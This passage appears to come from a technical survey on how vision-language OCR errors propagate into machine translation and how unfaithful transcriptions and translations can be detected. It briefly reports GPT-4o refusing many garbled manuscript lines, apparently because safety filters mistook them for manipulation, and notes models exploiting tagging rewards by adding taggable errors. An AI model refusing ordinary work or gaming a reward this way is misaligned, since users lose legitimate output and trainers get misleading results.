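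Karamolegkou and colleagues found that text-only correction significantly improved four of seven systems in Ancient Greek but worsened six of seven in Arabic, so results in one language may not carry over to another. *When Low CER is Not Enough* points out that most research has focused on the errors of conventional OCR. If a vision-language model has replaced one plausible name with another, its output contains no garbled string for a corrector to find.

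### How recognition errors affect translation

Some translation models handle misspelled input much better than others. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words in a test set. They measured quality with COMET, an automatic neural-network score, and estimated how many points each model would lose if every word had a swap. These are the results for English to French.

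| Model | Type | Score on clean text | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | NMT, one language pair | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | NMT, 202 languages | 88.1 | 21.8 |
| Tower, 7 billion parameters | language model | 88.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | language model | 88.8 | 4.5 |

The models were almost equally good on clean text. On misspelled text, NLLB did far better than OPUS although both are conventional neural machine translation (NMT) networks, so the type of model doesn't fully explain the differences. Size doesn't fully explain them either, since a 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 network was nearly as sensitive to misspellings as OPUS, while an NLLB network of similar size was not.

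Tolerance of errors also varies by language. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos generally harmed translation into English more than translation out of it, especially from languages such as Armenian and Georgian. Training on damaged text can help. In *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025), simulated manuscript damage lowered scores by about 20% for models trained on clean or nearly clean text, but by about 6% for models trained on heavily damaged text, though the latter did worse on clean manuscripts.

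Tolerance of misspellings is useful when the damaged text still determines the correct word. "Wintess" contains all the letters of "witness", but a model that translates "Kre1zner" as "Kreuzner" is guessing the missing letter. A translation model can make such guesses even if the pipeline has no correction stage. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) notes that translation models sometimes repair OCR errors using their language priors. In the French-to-English tests by Peters and Martins, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent English as the number of misspellings rose, so fluency was a poor guide to whether the source was damaged.

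Some misreadings already look like valid text. Gómez Rey and colleagues describe OCR that misread the name of the Visigothic king Liuva II as "Liuva 11". A question-answering system built on the text then named "Liuva 11" as the king Witeric deposed. A translator could easily miss the error because "11" is a valid number.

### Whether to correct before translating

A separate corrector helps weak translation models most. In English-to-French translation, correcting the misspelled input raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points when at least half the words had errors, but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. Real text contains fewer errors, so there is less to gain. On Reddit posts translated by Tower, the stronger of two correctors improved 29% of the translations and worsened 35%.

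Bui, Arafat and colleagues (2026), in *When Simpler Is Better*, tested a three-step pipeline on lines from medieval Latin manuscripts. TRIDIS, a recogniser for medieval documents, transcribed each line, ByT5, a small text-only model, corrected the transcription, and GPT-4o translated the corrected text. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

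| Input to GPT-4o | chrF |
|---|---|
| image only | 19.7 |
| image and OCR text | 26.0 |
| image, OCR text and corrected text | 25.8 |
| expert transcription, no image | 27.9 |

The corrected text made no significant difference to chrF and slightly but significantly lowered the COMET score. The corrected text contained a repetition loop in 0.6% of lines, and the translations of those lines scored about seven points lower than the rest. In one case, GPT-4o wrote "parts" 22 times before translating the line, although it also had the image and the uncorrected text.

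Even a perfect transcription would have added only about two chrF points, but this may understate the harm from recognition errors. The human translations were literary and often loose, so chrF may miss many errors of meaning. Garbled input also caused refusals. GPT-4o refused 1.3% of lines when it had only the image, but 18% when it also received text from PaddleOCR, which was poor at reading these manuscripts. Bui and colleagues think its safety filters misclassified garbled strings as attempts to manipulate the model.

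GPT-4o translated better from TRIDIS's text than from that of another recogniser, TrOCR, even though TRIDIS had a higher CER (45%, compared with 35% for TrOCR). TRIDIS writes out the scribes' abbreviations in full. This counts as an error when the reference transcription keeps the abbreviations, but it makes the Latin easier to translate.

### Translating straight from the image

A vision-language model (VLM) can also translate a page without a separate recognition stage, which lets it use the layout, surrounding pictures and appearance of damaged letters when choosing a translation. *BOOM* (2025), which describes a system for translating lectures, found that including the image improved translation into most of the languages tested, particularly for short text such as diagram labels. But the system performed best when given the correct source text and layout, so accurate recognition still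 mattered.

Which of the two approaches works better depends on the models. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text* (2026), chains of OCR and a language model beat Translatotron-V, a dedicated image translation network, but general-purpose VLMs matched or beat the chains. *MMTIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, translating directly from the image, beat a chain of dots.ocr and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to OCR errors, but the two systems also used different translators. In the Latin experiment, GPT-4o did much worse with the image alone, presumably because it had trouble reading the handwriting.

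Direct translation leaves no transcription to inspect. If "Kreuzner" appears in the English translation, a reviewer who can't read German can only compare it with the page, and nobody can tell whether the model misread the name or changed it while translating. As a compromise, one model can write the transcription first and then the translation. *OmniFusion* (2025) trains a model to do this and calls it self-cascading. Reviewers can check the transcription, but it is not independent evidence, because the same language prior may have influenced both texts.

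### What a chained system should keep

A chain loses evidence only if the system discards each stage's input. Karamolegkou and colleagues recommend keeping a record of where text came from when fidelity matters. For the police report, that record would include:

- the page image, with the coordinates of each line or word
- the raw recognition, "Kre1zner", and any confidence scores
- the edit: character 14 of the line changed from "1" to "u", and which model changed it
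- the German sentence that each English sentence translates

Software can find the edits by comparing the raw and corrected texts. This is more reliable than asking the corrector to list its changes, because the list may be incomplete. If TRIDIS or another recogniser expands abbreviations as it reads, the comparison can't find those changes because they are already in the raw text, so the system also needs to record the recogniser's transcription rules.

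Reviewers need the page image as well as the raw OCR text. Source Library, which digitises and translates old books, compares translations with the OCR text and finds larger differences for manuscripts than for print, but this comparison can't detect a misreading that both texts share. With the image and the raw text, a reviewer could list every edit to a name or number and check each one against the page. Until then, the translation could mark an uncertain name, as in "Kre[?]zner".

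## Detecting unfaithful transcriptions

Calculating an error rate requires a correct transcription to compare against, and an archive with three million scanned pages doesn't have one. Archivists can still look for signs of error, such as low probabilities in the model's output, disagreement between two transcriptions of the same page, or an impossible date. Each method catches only some kinds of error.

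### Token probability

Conventional OCR engines usually return a confidence score for each word or line, based on the probabilities of its characters. For a VLM, a common score for a word or field of $k$ tokens is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right).$$

Suppose a model misreads the name "Kretzner" and writes "Kre", "uz" and "ner" with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.83, which looks fairly confident even though the misread part had a probability of only 0.60. The lowest probability is a better warning. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) looks for errors by measuring uncertainty, as entropy, in short sliding windows of tokens, so that a long confident passage doesn't hide a brief uncertain one.

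A more basic problem is that the language prior can produce a high score by itself. If a page has the misprint "Amercia" after "the United States of", a model may still write "America" with a probability of 0.99. So although a low score is a good reason to check a word, a high score doesn't show that the word is on the page. Image gain addresses this by comparing the word's probability with and without the image, but its relation to errors varied from model to model.

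Restricting the output can also inflate the score. If a program accepts only digits in a field, it rescales their probabilities to add up to one. A model that gave "7" a probability of 2%, and the other digits almost nothing, would then appear nearly certain of "7". *Native Association* (2026) describes a system that reads the numbers on players' shirts and avoids this problem by recomputing the probabilities without the restriction. The paper also notes that closed VLM services do not return such scores by default.

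*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) compared several ways of deciding whether to accept a VLM's answer to a question about text in an image or video. The table shows the percentage of these decisions that were right.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Ask the model to rate its answer from 1 to 5 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Tell the model to write "I don't know" if uncertain | 42.7 | 50.4 |
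| Compare five runs | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Train a VLM to judge the answers | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| Train probes on the model's internal states | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Qwen almost never wrote "I don't know", so its score of 42.7% is the share of its answers that were right. Rejecting every answer would have scored about 57%, only ten points less than token probability did.

The probes are small networks that predict from a model's internal numbers whether its answer is right. They worked best in the middle layers, which suggests that those layers contain some information about the model's errors that its final probabilities do not. But probes require access to the model's internals and may not transfer to new material. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen's probes on questions about charts, maps and web pages, the probes scored only 53.7% on the other three datasets, while comparing repeated runs scored 68.0%.

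Most of these scores also need a threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it once on another.

### Repeated runs

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time. Comparing several runs can reveal guessing, but only if something varies between them. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so the runs can match even when the transcription is wrong.

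Source Library tested Gemini models on a few pages in each of five scripts. At a temperature of 0, Gemini Flash Lite produced the same output in all three runs on each of three Hebrew pages. One page came from a manuscript of the Key of Solomon, a book of magic. Flash Lite's output for that page was 15,957 characters long and mostly repeated one sentence about a great secret, while Gemini Flash's reading had 587 characters. At a temperature of 0.3, Flash Lite's three outputs for each Hebrew page all differed from one another.

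Requiring an exact match between runs causes false alarms, however. Gemini Flash's runs on Sanskrit pages often differed but shared about 98% of their characters. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, distinguishes a few doubtful letters from a completely different reading. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (2026) varies the position of the image instead of the temperature and withholds outputs that fail the comparison.

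Random variation between runs doesn't expose an error that the model makes with confidence. If it wrongly writes "America" with a probability of 0.99, five independent runs will all contain the error 95% of the time.

### Agreement between models

A second model is more likely to make different mistakes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, base a detection method on the idea that correct readings of a page converge while wrong ones diverge. For two outputs $a$ and $b$, a simple measure of disagreement is

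$$d(a,b) = \frac{\text{edit distance between } a \text{ and } b}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

The paper's own measure turns similarities like these into an entropy, which makes the measure harder to interpret. In the paper's worked example, three nearly identical readings get almost the highest possible entropy, although high entropy is supposed to mean disagreement.

Agreement still did better than asking a VLM to grade a transcription against the image. On 1,000 PDF pages that people had graded for accuracy, it had an overall F1 score of 48 to 51, compared with 36 to 40 for the VLM judges. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) with recall (the share of relevant items that are found), here on a scale of 0 to 100. For the worst pages, agreement scored 65 to 70 and the judges 48 to 55. But two of the three judges beat it for the best pages, so agreement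 was more useful for finding bad transcriptions than for confirming good ones.

Comparing the outputs of several systems misses any error that they all make. *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) tested two VLMs and a CRNN on images of Manchu text. On 73 images, at least one of the three made an error, and on six of these all three made the same one. The best VLM misread 28 images, so comparing its output with the other two would have missed six of its errors, about a fifth. The comparison would also have flagged 45 images that this VLM read correctly but at least one of the others misread.

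Comparing transcriptions from different models is most useful when there are many plausible guesses. In the Berrutti archive, different VLMs filled the same unreadable region with different words, which a comparison would catch. Comparison helps least when one guess is much more likely than the rest. Two models trained on similar text will both tend to turn "Amercia" into "America", and a third would only make the error look better supported.

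### Comparison with a conventional engine

A conventional engine has a much weaker language prior, so it is less likely to make the same substitution. Suppose a typed line reads "Delivred to Mrs Hallet on 11 June", and a scratch makes the second 1 look like a 4. The two systems return:

- **VLM:** Delivered to Mrs Hallett on 14 June
- **Conventional engine:** Delivred t0 Mrs Ha11et on 14 June

A program can align the lines in the same way as for an error rate and flag every position where they differ.

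| Page | VLM | Conventional engine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivred | Delivered | Delivred | flagged, VLM wrong |
| to | to | t0 | flagged, VLM right |
| Mrs | Mrs | Mrs | not flagged |
| Hallet | Hallett | Ha11et | flagged, both wrong |
| on | on | on | not flagged |
| 11 | 14 | 14 | **not flagged, both wrong** |
| June | June | June | not flagged |

The comparison finds the corrected misprint and the altered surname, but not the wrong date, because the same scratch led both systems to the same misreading despite their different priors. A reviewer has to check the page to resolve each flagged difference, since neither system transcribed the surname correctly.

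False alarms are the main drawback. On the Berrutti pages, docTR's median word error rate was 25%, so a comparison would flag around a quarter of the words on a typical page, mostly because of docTR's own errors. A program could ignore flags where the engine's reading isn't a word, but it would then miss "Hallett". Reviewing only names, dates and numbers would be a safer way to reduce the work.

It is also unclear how independent the errors are. *When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests that conventional systems and VLMs may fail in different places, but says this needs more experiments. In all six undetected cases in the Manchu test, the CRNN made the same mistake as both VLMs.

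A transcription can also be compared with the text stored in a PDF, if the PDF was exported from a word processor or typesetting program. *Not All VLMs Can Do OCR* did this for one page transcribed by GLM-OCR. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of words, and most of the differences involved hyphens, dashes and quotation marks. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the 23 differences against the page image and judged GLM-OCR's version correct each time. In a scanned PDF, any stored text usually comes from an earlier OCR program.

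### Missing and surplus text

A simple check for missing text compares the length of the output with the amount of ink on the page. If a page has $K$ dark pixels and similar pages average $k$ dark pixels per character, it should contain about

$$\hat n = \frac{K}{k}$$

characters. A page with 300,000 dark pixels, in a book that averages 150 per character, should have about 2,000. An output of 1,300 characters suggests that the model skipped something, and one of 16,000 is almost certainly a loop. Pictures, stains and bold type all distort the estimate. A missing line of 60 characters would change the length by only 3%, which is probably less than the normal variation between pages.

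The length of another model's output can serve the same purpose, and Source Library treats a fivefold difference as a near-certain sign of hallucination. However, both models can fail at once. On another Hebrew manuscript page, Gemini Flash Lite wrote 17,868 characters and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 16,400. Comparing only those two lengths would not have flagged the page, but comparing them with Gemini Flash's 660 characters did.

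Normal length is weak evidence that a transcription is accurate. Turning on reasoning mode cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's output for the Key of Solomon page from about 10,000 characters to 1,009, which Source Library counts as a fix. But the shorter text describes clay vessels and a piece of lead, whereas Gemini Flash's describes a silver disc. At least one of the two readings must be largely wrong, yet both would pass a length check.

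Length checks also do little for typical pages. When Karamolegkou and colleagues withheld outputs based on their length, no system's median error rate improved in Greek or Arabic. Loops affected only 1.1% of olmOCR-2-7B's Greek pages, for example, which is too few to move a median.

Text boxes give more precise information. A program can match a conventional engine's rough reading of each box to the most similar stretch of the VLM's output. A box without a match suggests that the VLM skipped text, and its position shows the reviewer where to look. Any output left without a box of its own may be repeated or invented, such as a thirteenth name that the VLM adds to a list of twelve.

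This check misses any line that the detector also missed, and stains that look like text cause false alarms. It also usually misses wrong words within a line, because the match has to be loose enough to allow for the recogniser's own mistakes.

### Dates, totals and identifiers

Some errors contradict a rule, so a program can find them without a second reading. There is no 31 June, for instance, and a reply can't be older than the letter it answers. Weekdays are especially useful for checking dates. If a memo dated "Saturday 14 June 1975" becomes "Saturday 14 June 1977" in transcription, the program can detect the error because 14 June 1977 was a Tuesday.

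On an invoice, the items should add up to the total. If they don't, at least one number is wrong, but the sum doesn't show which. The mistake may be in the original, in which case a faithful transcription would keep it. A transcription with errors can still add up, because two misreadings can cancel out or a VLM might alter the total to match.

Many identifiers end in a check digit calculated from the others. Swedish organisation numbers, which GPT-4o often got wrong on receipts, have ten digits. To check one, a program doubles every other digit, starting with the first, and adds up all the resulting digits, counting 12 as 1 + 2. The sum must be divisible by 10. For the invented number 556123-4567, it is

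$$1+5+3+1+4+3+8+5+3+7 = 40.$$

If a model misreads the 3 as an 8, the sum becomes 45 and the check fails. The check detects any single wrong digit, but a random ten-digit number has a one-in-ten chance of passing, and a real number belonging to the wrong company always passes.

A company register can catch that error, because the number and the merchant's name should match. Registers are less reliable for people's names, which may be missing or have several spellings. A program that replaces an unlisted name with the nearest listed one would also be rewriting the text. None of these checks can catch an error in an ordinary sentence, or a wrong date that is still possible.

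### Training a model to leave gaps

A model could save some of this work by marking what it can't read. *Seeing is Believing?* introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions about damaged identity cards, receipts and other documents. Its developers blurred or covered parts of the answers and sorted the characters by how readable they were. A model should transcribe clear characters, identify and transcribe those partly hidden but recognisable, and leave a space for each one that no one could read. If the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly hidden and "ti" is completely covered, the right answer is "Beau", two spaces and "ful".

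The developers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples that included written reasoning about damaged text. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on

$$c_1 s_{\text{unclear}} + c_2 s_{\text{clear}} + c_3 s_{\text{final}}.$$

Each $s$ measures how closely the output matches the correct version for the unclear characters, the clear characters or the final answer. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The weights $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ set how much each part counts, and a further factor depends on the number of characters in each category. Guessing hidden letters or leaving readable ones blank lowers the final score.

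The benchmark scores are also text similarities, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained model, fine-tuning only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained model, with reinforcement learning | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

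The paper describes the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy", but the scores don't count hallucinations. GPT-4o's 22.78 on clear characters is also implausibly low for a model that reads ordinary receipts fairly well. Much of the gap may come from the answer format, which only the trained model had practised.

The comparison between rewards is more informative because the training was otherwise similar. When the reward covered only clear characters, the score on unclear ones was 44.15 instead of 61.34. The training also did little harm to ordinary reading. Scores on three parts of a standard OCR test stayed within two points of the original model's.

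The paper doesn't report how often the model left a readable character blank or filled in a hidden one, so it is unclear whether the model leaves too many blanks or too few. A space is also a poor way to mark a hidden character. The space in "1 500" could stand for a hidden digit or separate the thousands, and software often removes extra spaces.

### Training a model to tag doubtful words

In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the model guess but trained it to put tags around text it had probably got wrong. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the tags depend on how reliable the transcription is, not how legible the page is, so the model should leave a blurred word untagged if it can correctly complete it from context. This suits a reader who wants correct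 text, but a historian may also want to know which words were guesses.

To create the first training examples, the researchers had a model transcribe damaged pages, compared the results with the correct text, and inserted tags around the errors. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$R = \max\{0,\; (1-e) + \lambda\,\eta\,e\,F_\beta\}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PQ}{\beta^2P+Q}.$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $P$ is the share of tagged text that is wrong (precision), and $Q$ is the share of errors that have tags (recall). With $\beta = 0.5$, precision counts for more than recall. The factor $\eta$ is normally 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. These are the rewards for some possible outputs:

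| Error rate | Tags | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 0.80 |
| 20% | every word | 0.84 |
| 20% | half the errors, no correct words | 0.95 |
| 20% | all the errors, no correct words | 0.98 |
| 10% | all the errors, no correct words | 0.99 |

The model gains little by tagging everything, and it always gets a slightly higher reward for fixing an error than for tagging it. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ to 1, that advantage disappeared. The F1 score for tags rose to 0.811, on a scale of 0 to 1, but word accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767 because the model made extra errors that it could tag.

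The model tagged too many correct words when $\beta$ was 1.2, which favours recall. Without the initial tagged examples, it learned almost no useful tagging and had an F1 score of 0.009. The model could also shorten its output, because missing text next to a tag counts as tagged. The factor $\eta$ discourages this by halving the reward for tags when the output's length is too far from that of the correct text.

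With the chosen settings, the tags reached an F1 score of 0.685. According to Paper Notes, an entropy threshold scored 0.410 and a comparison of five models scored 0.491. Tagging every word would have scored about 0.28. General-purpose models usefully tagged very few of their errors. The best of those tested, Claude Opus 4, scored 0.205, though all of these models are now old.

The trained model's recall was 0.620, which implies a precision of about 0.77. On a 1,000-word page with 160 errors, it would tag about 100 of them, along with 30 correct words. It would miss the other 60 errors, so about one in 14 untagged words would be wrong.

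Those figures come from images of Project Gutenberg book pages that the researchers heavily damaged with blur, noise and other defects. Many of these books are well known, and a model may have seen them in training, so its guesses from context are more likely to be right than with an unpublished letter. On real archival pages, the model could leave more of its wrong guesses untagged.

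## Detecting unfaithful translations

Unlike a faithful transcription, which has the same characters as the page, a faithful translation may share only names and numbers with its source, so software can't find additions and omissions by comparing the two texts letter by letter. It has to use signals from the model that wrote the translation, or a second model that can compare meaning across languages.

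| Detector | Input | Score | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | the translating model's token probabilities | average per token | additions that are easy to predict, and most omissions |
| Source contribution | the translating model's internal calculations | the source's share of influence on the output | short additions in a long sentence |
| Attention pattern | the model's attention, plus attention from good translations | distance from the normal pattern | invented text with a normal pattern |
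| Sentence similarity | both texts | closeness of two sentence vectors | small changes, and languages with little training data |
| Word alignment | both texts | words without a counterpart | wrong words that still find a partner |
| Quality estimation | both texts | predicted human rating | gaps in otherwise good text |
| Language model as judge | both texts and a prompt | a rating or a list of errors | minor errors and their exact position |

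### Scores for whole sentences

Length-normalised log-probability is the average over the $T$ tokens of the translation:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

A score of −0.7 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.5.

Source contribution uses the kind of measurement that Voita and colleagues applied to translation networks. If $c_{t,i}$ is the share of output token $t$ that comes from source token $i$, the score is

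$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} c_{t,i}.$$

A low contribution from the source text suggests that the network wrote the sentence mostly from its own earlier output. To look for omissions, researchers measure how much each source token contributed to the translation. A source word that contributed almost nothing may be missing from the translation.

Sentence similarity needs no access to the translating model. LaBSE, a network trained on sentence pairs, turns the source and the translation into vectors $e(x)$ and $e(y)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A related method uses a network that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and multiplies the two directions:

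$$p(x \Rightarrow y)\; p(y \Rightarrow x).$$

An invented detail lowers the first factor because the source doesn't imply it. An omission lowers the second because the translation no longer implies everything in the source. The product alone doesn't show whether the translation added or omitted something.

### Early comparisons on German–English output

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores on the 3,415 German–English translations that professional translators labeled for Guerreiro and colleagues. In the table, AUC measures how well a score ranks hallucinations above other output, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

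| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision | AUC, fully detached only | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source contribution | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| Entailment in both directions | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
| COMET-QE (quality estimation) | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

Most detectors could easily recognise output unrelated to the source. Catching 90% of all hallucinations was much harder, and even with LaBSE about three-quarters of the flags were false alarms. COMET-QE did worst because it gave hallucinations and milder errors similar scores. Dale and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which contains few very bad translations.

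Some early tests also penalized detectors for flagging smaller faults. In their natural test sets, Xu and colleagues classed 97 incomplete translations as "non-hallucination", along with translations that had a few unfaithful phrases.

### HalOmi and the other languages

Much the same team (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) then built *HalOmi*, a test set with labels for both additions and omissions. It covers 18 translation directions: English to and from eight languages, and Spanish to and from Yoruba. Professional translators marked the invented words in each translation and the source words missing from it. All the translations came from a small version of NLLB, the conventional network later included in WMT25. The researchers chose some translations at random and others because existing detectors rated them badly, so the test set doesn't show how often the network fails in ordinary use.

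Several conclusions from German–English did not hold up. A method that detects abnormal attention patterns had done well on that pair but now ranked hallucinations at close to chance. The entailment method also dropped close to chance for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, which were scarce in its underlying model's training data. Plain log-probability was the most consistent of the earlier methods. BLASER 2.0-QE, a newer model trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, matched the best detectors in languages with plentiful data and beat them in the others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best average scores for hallucinations were 0.89 in languages with plentiful data and 0.79 in those with little.

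Omissions were generally harder to detect. The best method was reversed source contribution, which looks for source words that the network didn't use. It requires access to the network's internal calculations, which commercial services rarely provide, so most people who translate with a closed language model couldn't use it.

### Why a two-word addition gets through

These are scores for some of HalOmi's English–Spanish translations. "Use of source" is the reversed contribution, and higher is better in every column.

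| Translation | Log-probability | Source contribution | Use of source | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct sentence about Wikipedia | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| "Kemet." correctly left unchanged | −2.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| "the House" becomes "Cámara de Representantes" | −0.39 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "in a way" omitted | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| second of two sentences omitted | −0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
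| a timestamp becomes a sentence about a social security bill | −2.40 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The invented bill stands out, and so does the missing sentence in the column designed for omissions. The annotators marked the translation with "de Representantes" as a hallucination, but it scores at least as well as the correct Wikipedia sentence in every column. Their label is debatable, since "the House" here means the House of Representatives. "Kemet.", which is correct but rare and very short, has the lowest log-probability.

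Averaging is the main reason that small additions disappear. Suppose a correct translation has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.40, and the model adds two tokens at −1.5 each. The new average is

$$\frac{20 \times (-0.40) + 2 \times (-1.5)}{22} = -0.50,$$

which is still better than the correct Wikipedia sentence. In a detached translation, every token could be at −1.5, and so would the average. The added tokens may not even be improbable. After a Dutch phrase for "the nuclear and ballistic missile programme of", the words for "North Korea" are easy to predict without the source.

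Sentence vectors have a similar weakness, since adding a few words can barely change them. If each word in a 20-word sentence contributed a vector of equal length at right angles to the others, adding two more words would lower the cosine similarity to the original only from 1 to $\sqrt{20/22} \approx 0.95$. Real sentence vectors are more complicated, but Vasileva and Sim also found LaBSE inadequate for detecting slight additions that stay on topic.

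Scoring each word separately avoids the averaging. When Dale and colleagues did this, source contributions detected both hallucinated and omitted words better than log-probability did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. In languages with plentiful data, comparing a token's probability with and without the source sentence also helped. Image gain is the same kind of comparison for transcription.

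### Words without a counterpart

Word alignment can be used to look for the same faults from outside the translating model. A simple aligner turns each word of both texts into a vector that reflects its context, calculates the similarity of every cross-text pair, and links two words if each is the other's best match. For example, if "Die Klinik in Lyon schließt am Freitag wegen Bauarbeiten" is translated as "The renowned private clinic in Lyon closes on Friday", the aligner should leave the added words "renowned private" and the omitted words "wegen Bauarbeiten" ("because of construction work") unlinked.

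| German | English | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Die | The | aligned |
| – | renowned private | **addition** |
| Klinik | clinic | aligned |
| in Lyon | in Lyon | aligned |
| schließt | closes | aligned |
| am Freitag | on Friday | aligned |
| wegen Bauarbeiten (because of building work) | – | **omission** |

Both sentences have nine words, so comparing their lengths would reveal nothing. The alignment also shows a reviewer where to look. It is much less useful for catching a wrong word that is similar in kind to the correct one. If the translation had "Monday" instead of "Friday", an aligner would probably still link it to "Freitag", since both are days of the week.

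Vasileva and Sim's alignment check flags a translation when a minimum number of consecutive words in it have no link to the source. They tried thresholds of two and three and report results for two, because a threshold of one caused too many false alarms. The check runs only over the translation, so it is a test for additions, and testing for omissions would require running it over the source.

They compared it with a quality model that their company had trained on about 850,000 sentence pairs with human-rated translations. They had prepared the model for this task by training it further on artificial additions in 13 language pairs.

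| Test set | Quality model: precision / recall | Alignment check: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMT24 output, mostly refusals and explanations | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| chunks of added text, reported by in-house linguists | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| examples from the company's own development work | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| additions of a word or two, English–Italian | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |

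The WMT24 test was easy because its examples of additions came from translations that people had scored 10 or less out of 100, and its error-free examples all had a perfect score.

For the smallest additions, the quality model found four of 22 and raised no false alarms. The alignment check found 17, but it also raised the 59 false alarms mentioned earlier. In one of those false alarms, "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" was translated as "i bambini avranno a disposizione 56 pezzi", literally "the children will have 56 pieces at their disposal". The Italian is fine, but the aligner couldn't link all of it to "get". Flagging anything that either method flagged gave the same result as the alignment check alone.

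Vasileva and Sim attribute the five misses to additions of a single word, such as "mozzafiato" ("breathtaking"). One of their examples, "e luminoso" ("and bright"), is two words long, so the aligner may have wrongly linked the "e" to something. A threshold on consecutive words fails whenever one incorrect link breaks up the addition.

### Alignment across a whole document

Stray links become much more common in long texts, where a name, a conjunction or a comma may occur hundreds of times and an aligner can easily link it to the wrong occurrence. Wastl and colleagues address this with CTFAlign, which first divides the grid of word similarities into four large blocks. It keeps the blocks that seem to correspond, along with their neighbours, then repeats the process with smaller blocks until it reaches single words. CTFAlign lowered the alignment error rate (where 0 is perfect) from 0.412 to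 0.326, averaged over three embedding models and six language pairs.

They also tried a simpler method that favours words at similar relative positions in the two documents. It did worse than using no constraint on an English–Japanese text where the positions drifted apart. A large omission would cause the same kind of drift by moving everything after it forward, so the method is poorly suited to finding one.

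To detect omissions, each source word $i$ gets the score

$$1 - \max_j S_{ij},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is its similarity to word $j$ of the translation. Swapping the two texts gives a score for additions. Wastl and colleagues tested this on whole documents from the annotated WMT24 data. With CTFAlign, the AUC for omitted words rose from 0.831 to 0.867 in English–German and from 0.733 to 0.788 in Japanese–Chinese. In other words, an omitted word scored higher than a retained one 87% and 79% of the time. That is useful for deciding what to check first. But omissions made up only about 1% of the text or less, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them would also flag many retained words.

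A language model could not replace the aligner. When given one example and asked to list the matching words, GPT-5.4-mini had error rates between 0.18 and 0.63 on sentences, but above 0.93 on documents in all six language pairs.

### Why quality scores stay high when text is missing

A quality estimation model learns from translations that people have rated, and predicts a rating from the source and the translation. If a translation omits one phrase but is otherwise correct, most of the evidence points to a high rating. Raters can also overlook an omission when the translation reads well, and the model then learns from a rating that is too high.

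*M2PO* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) measured the effect on HalOmi for two widely used quality models, xCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL. It added a "coverage" score, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of how much of the source's meaning survives. The first three columns of numbers are average scores out of 100, and the last two are correlations with the human labels, multiplied by 100.

| Score | No omission | Partial omission | Full omission | Correlation, all | Correlation without partial omissions |
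|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 79.5 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 62.4 | 73.1 |
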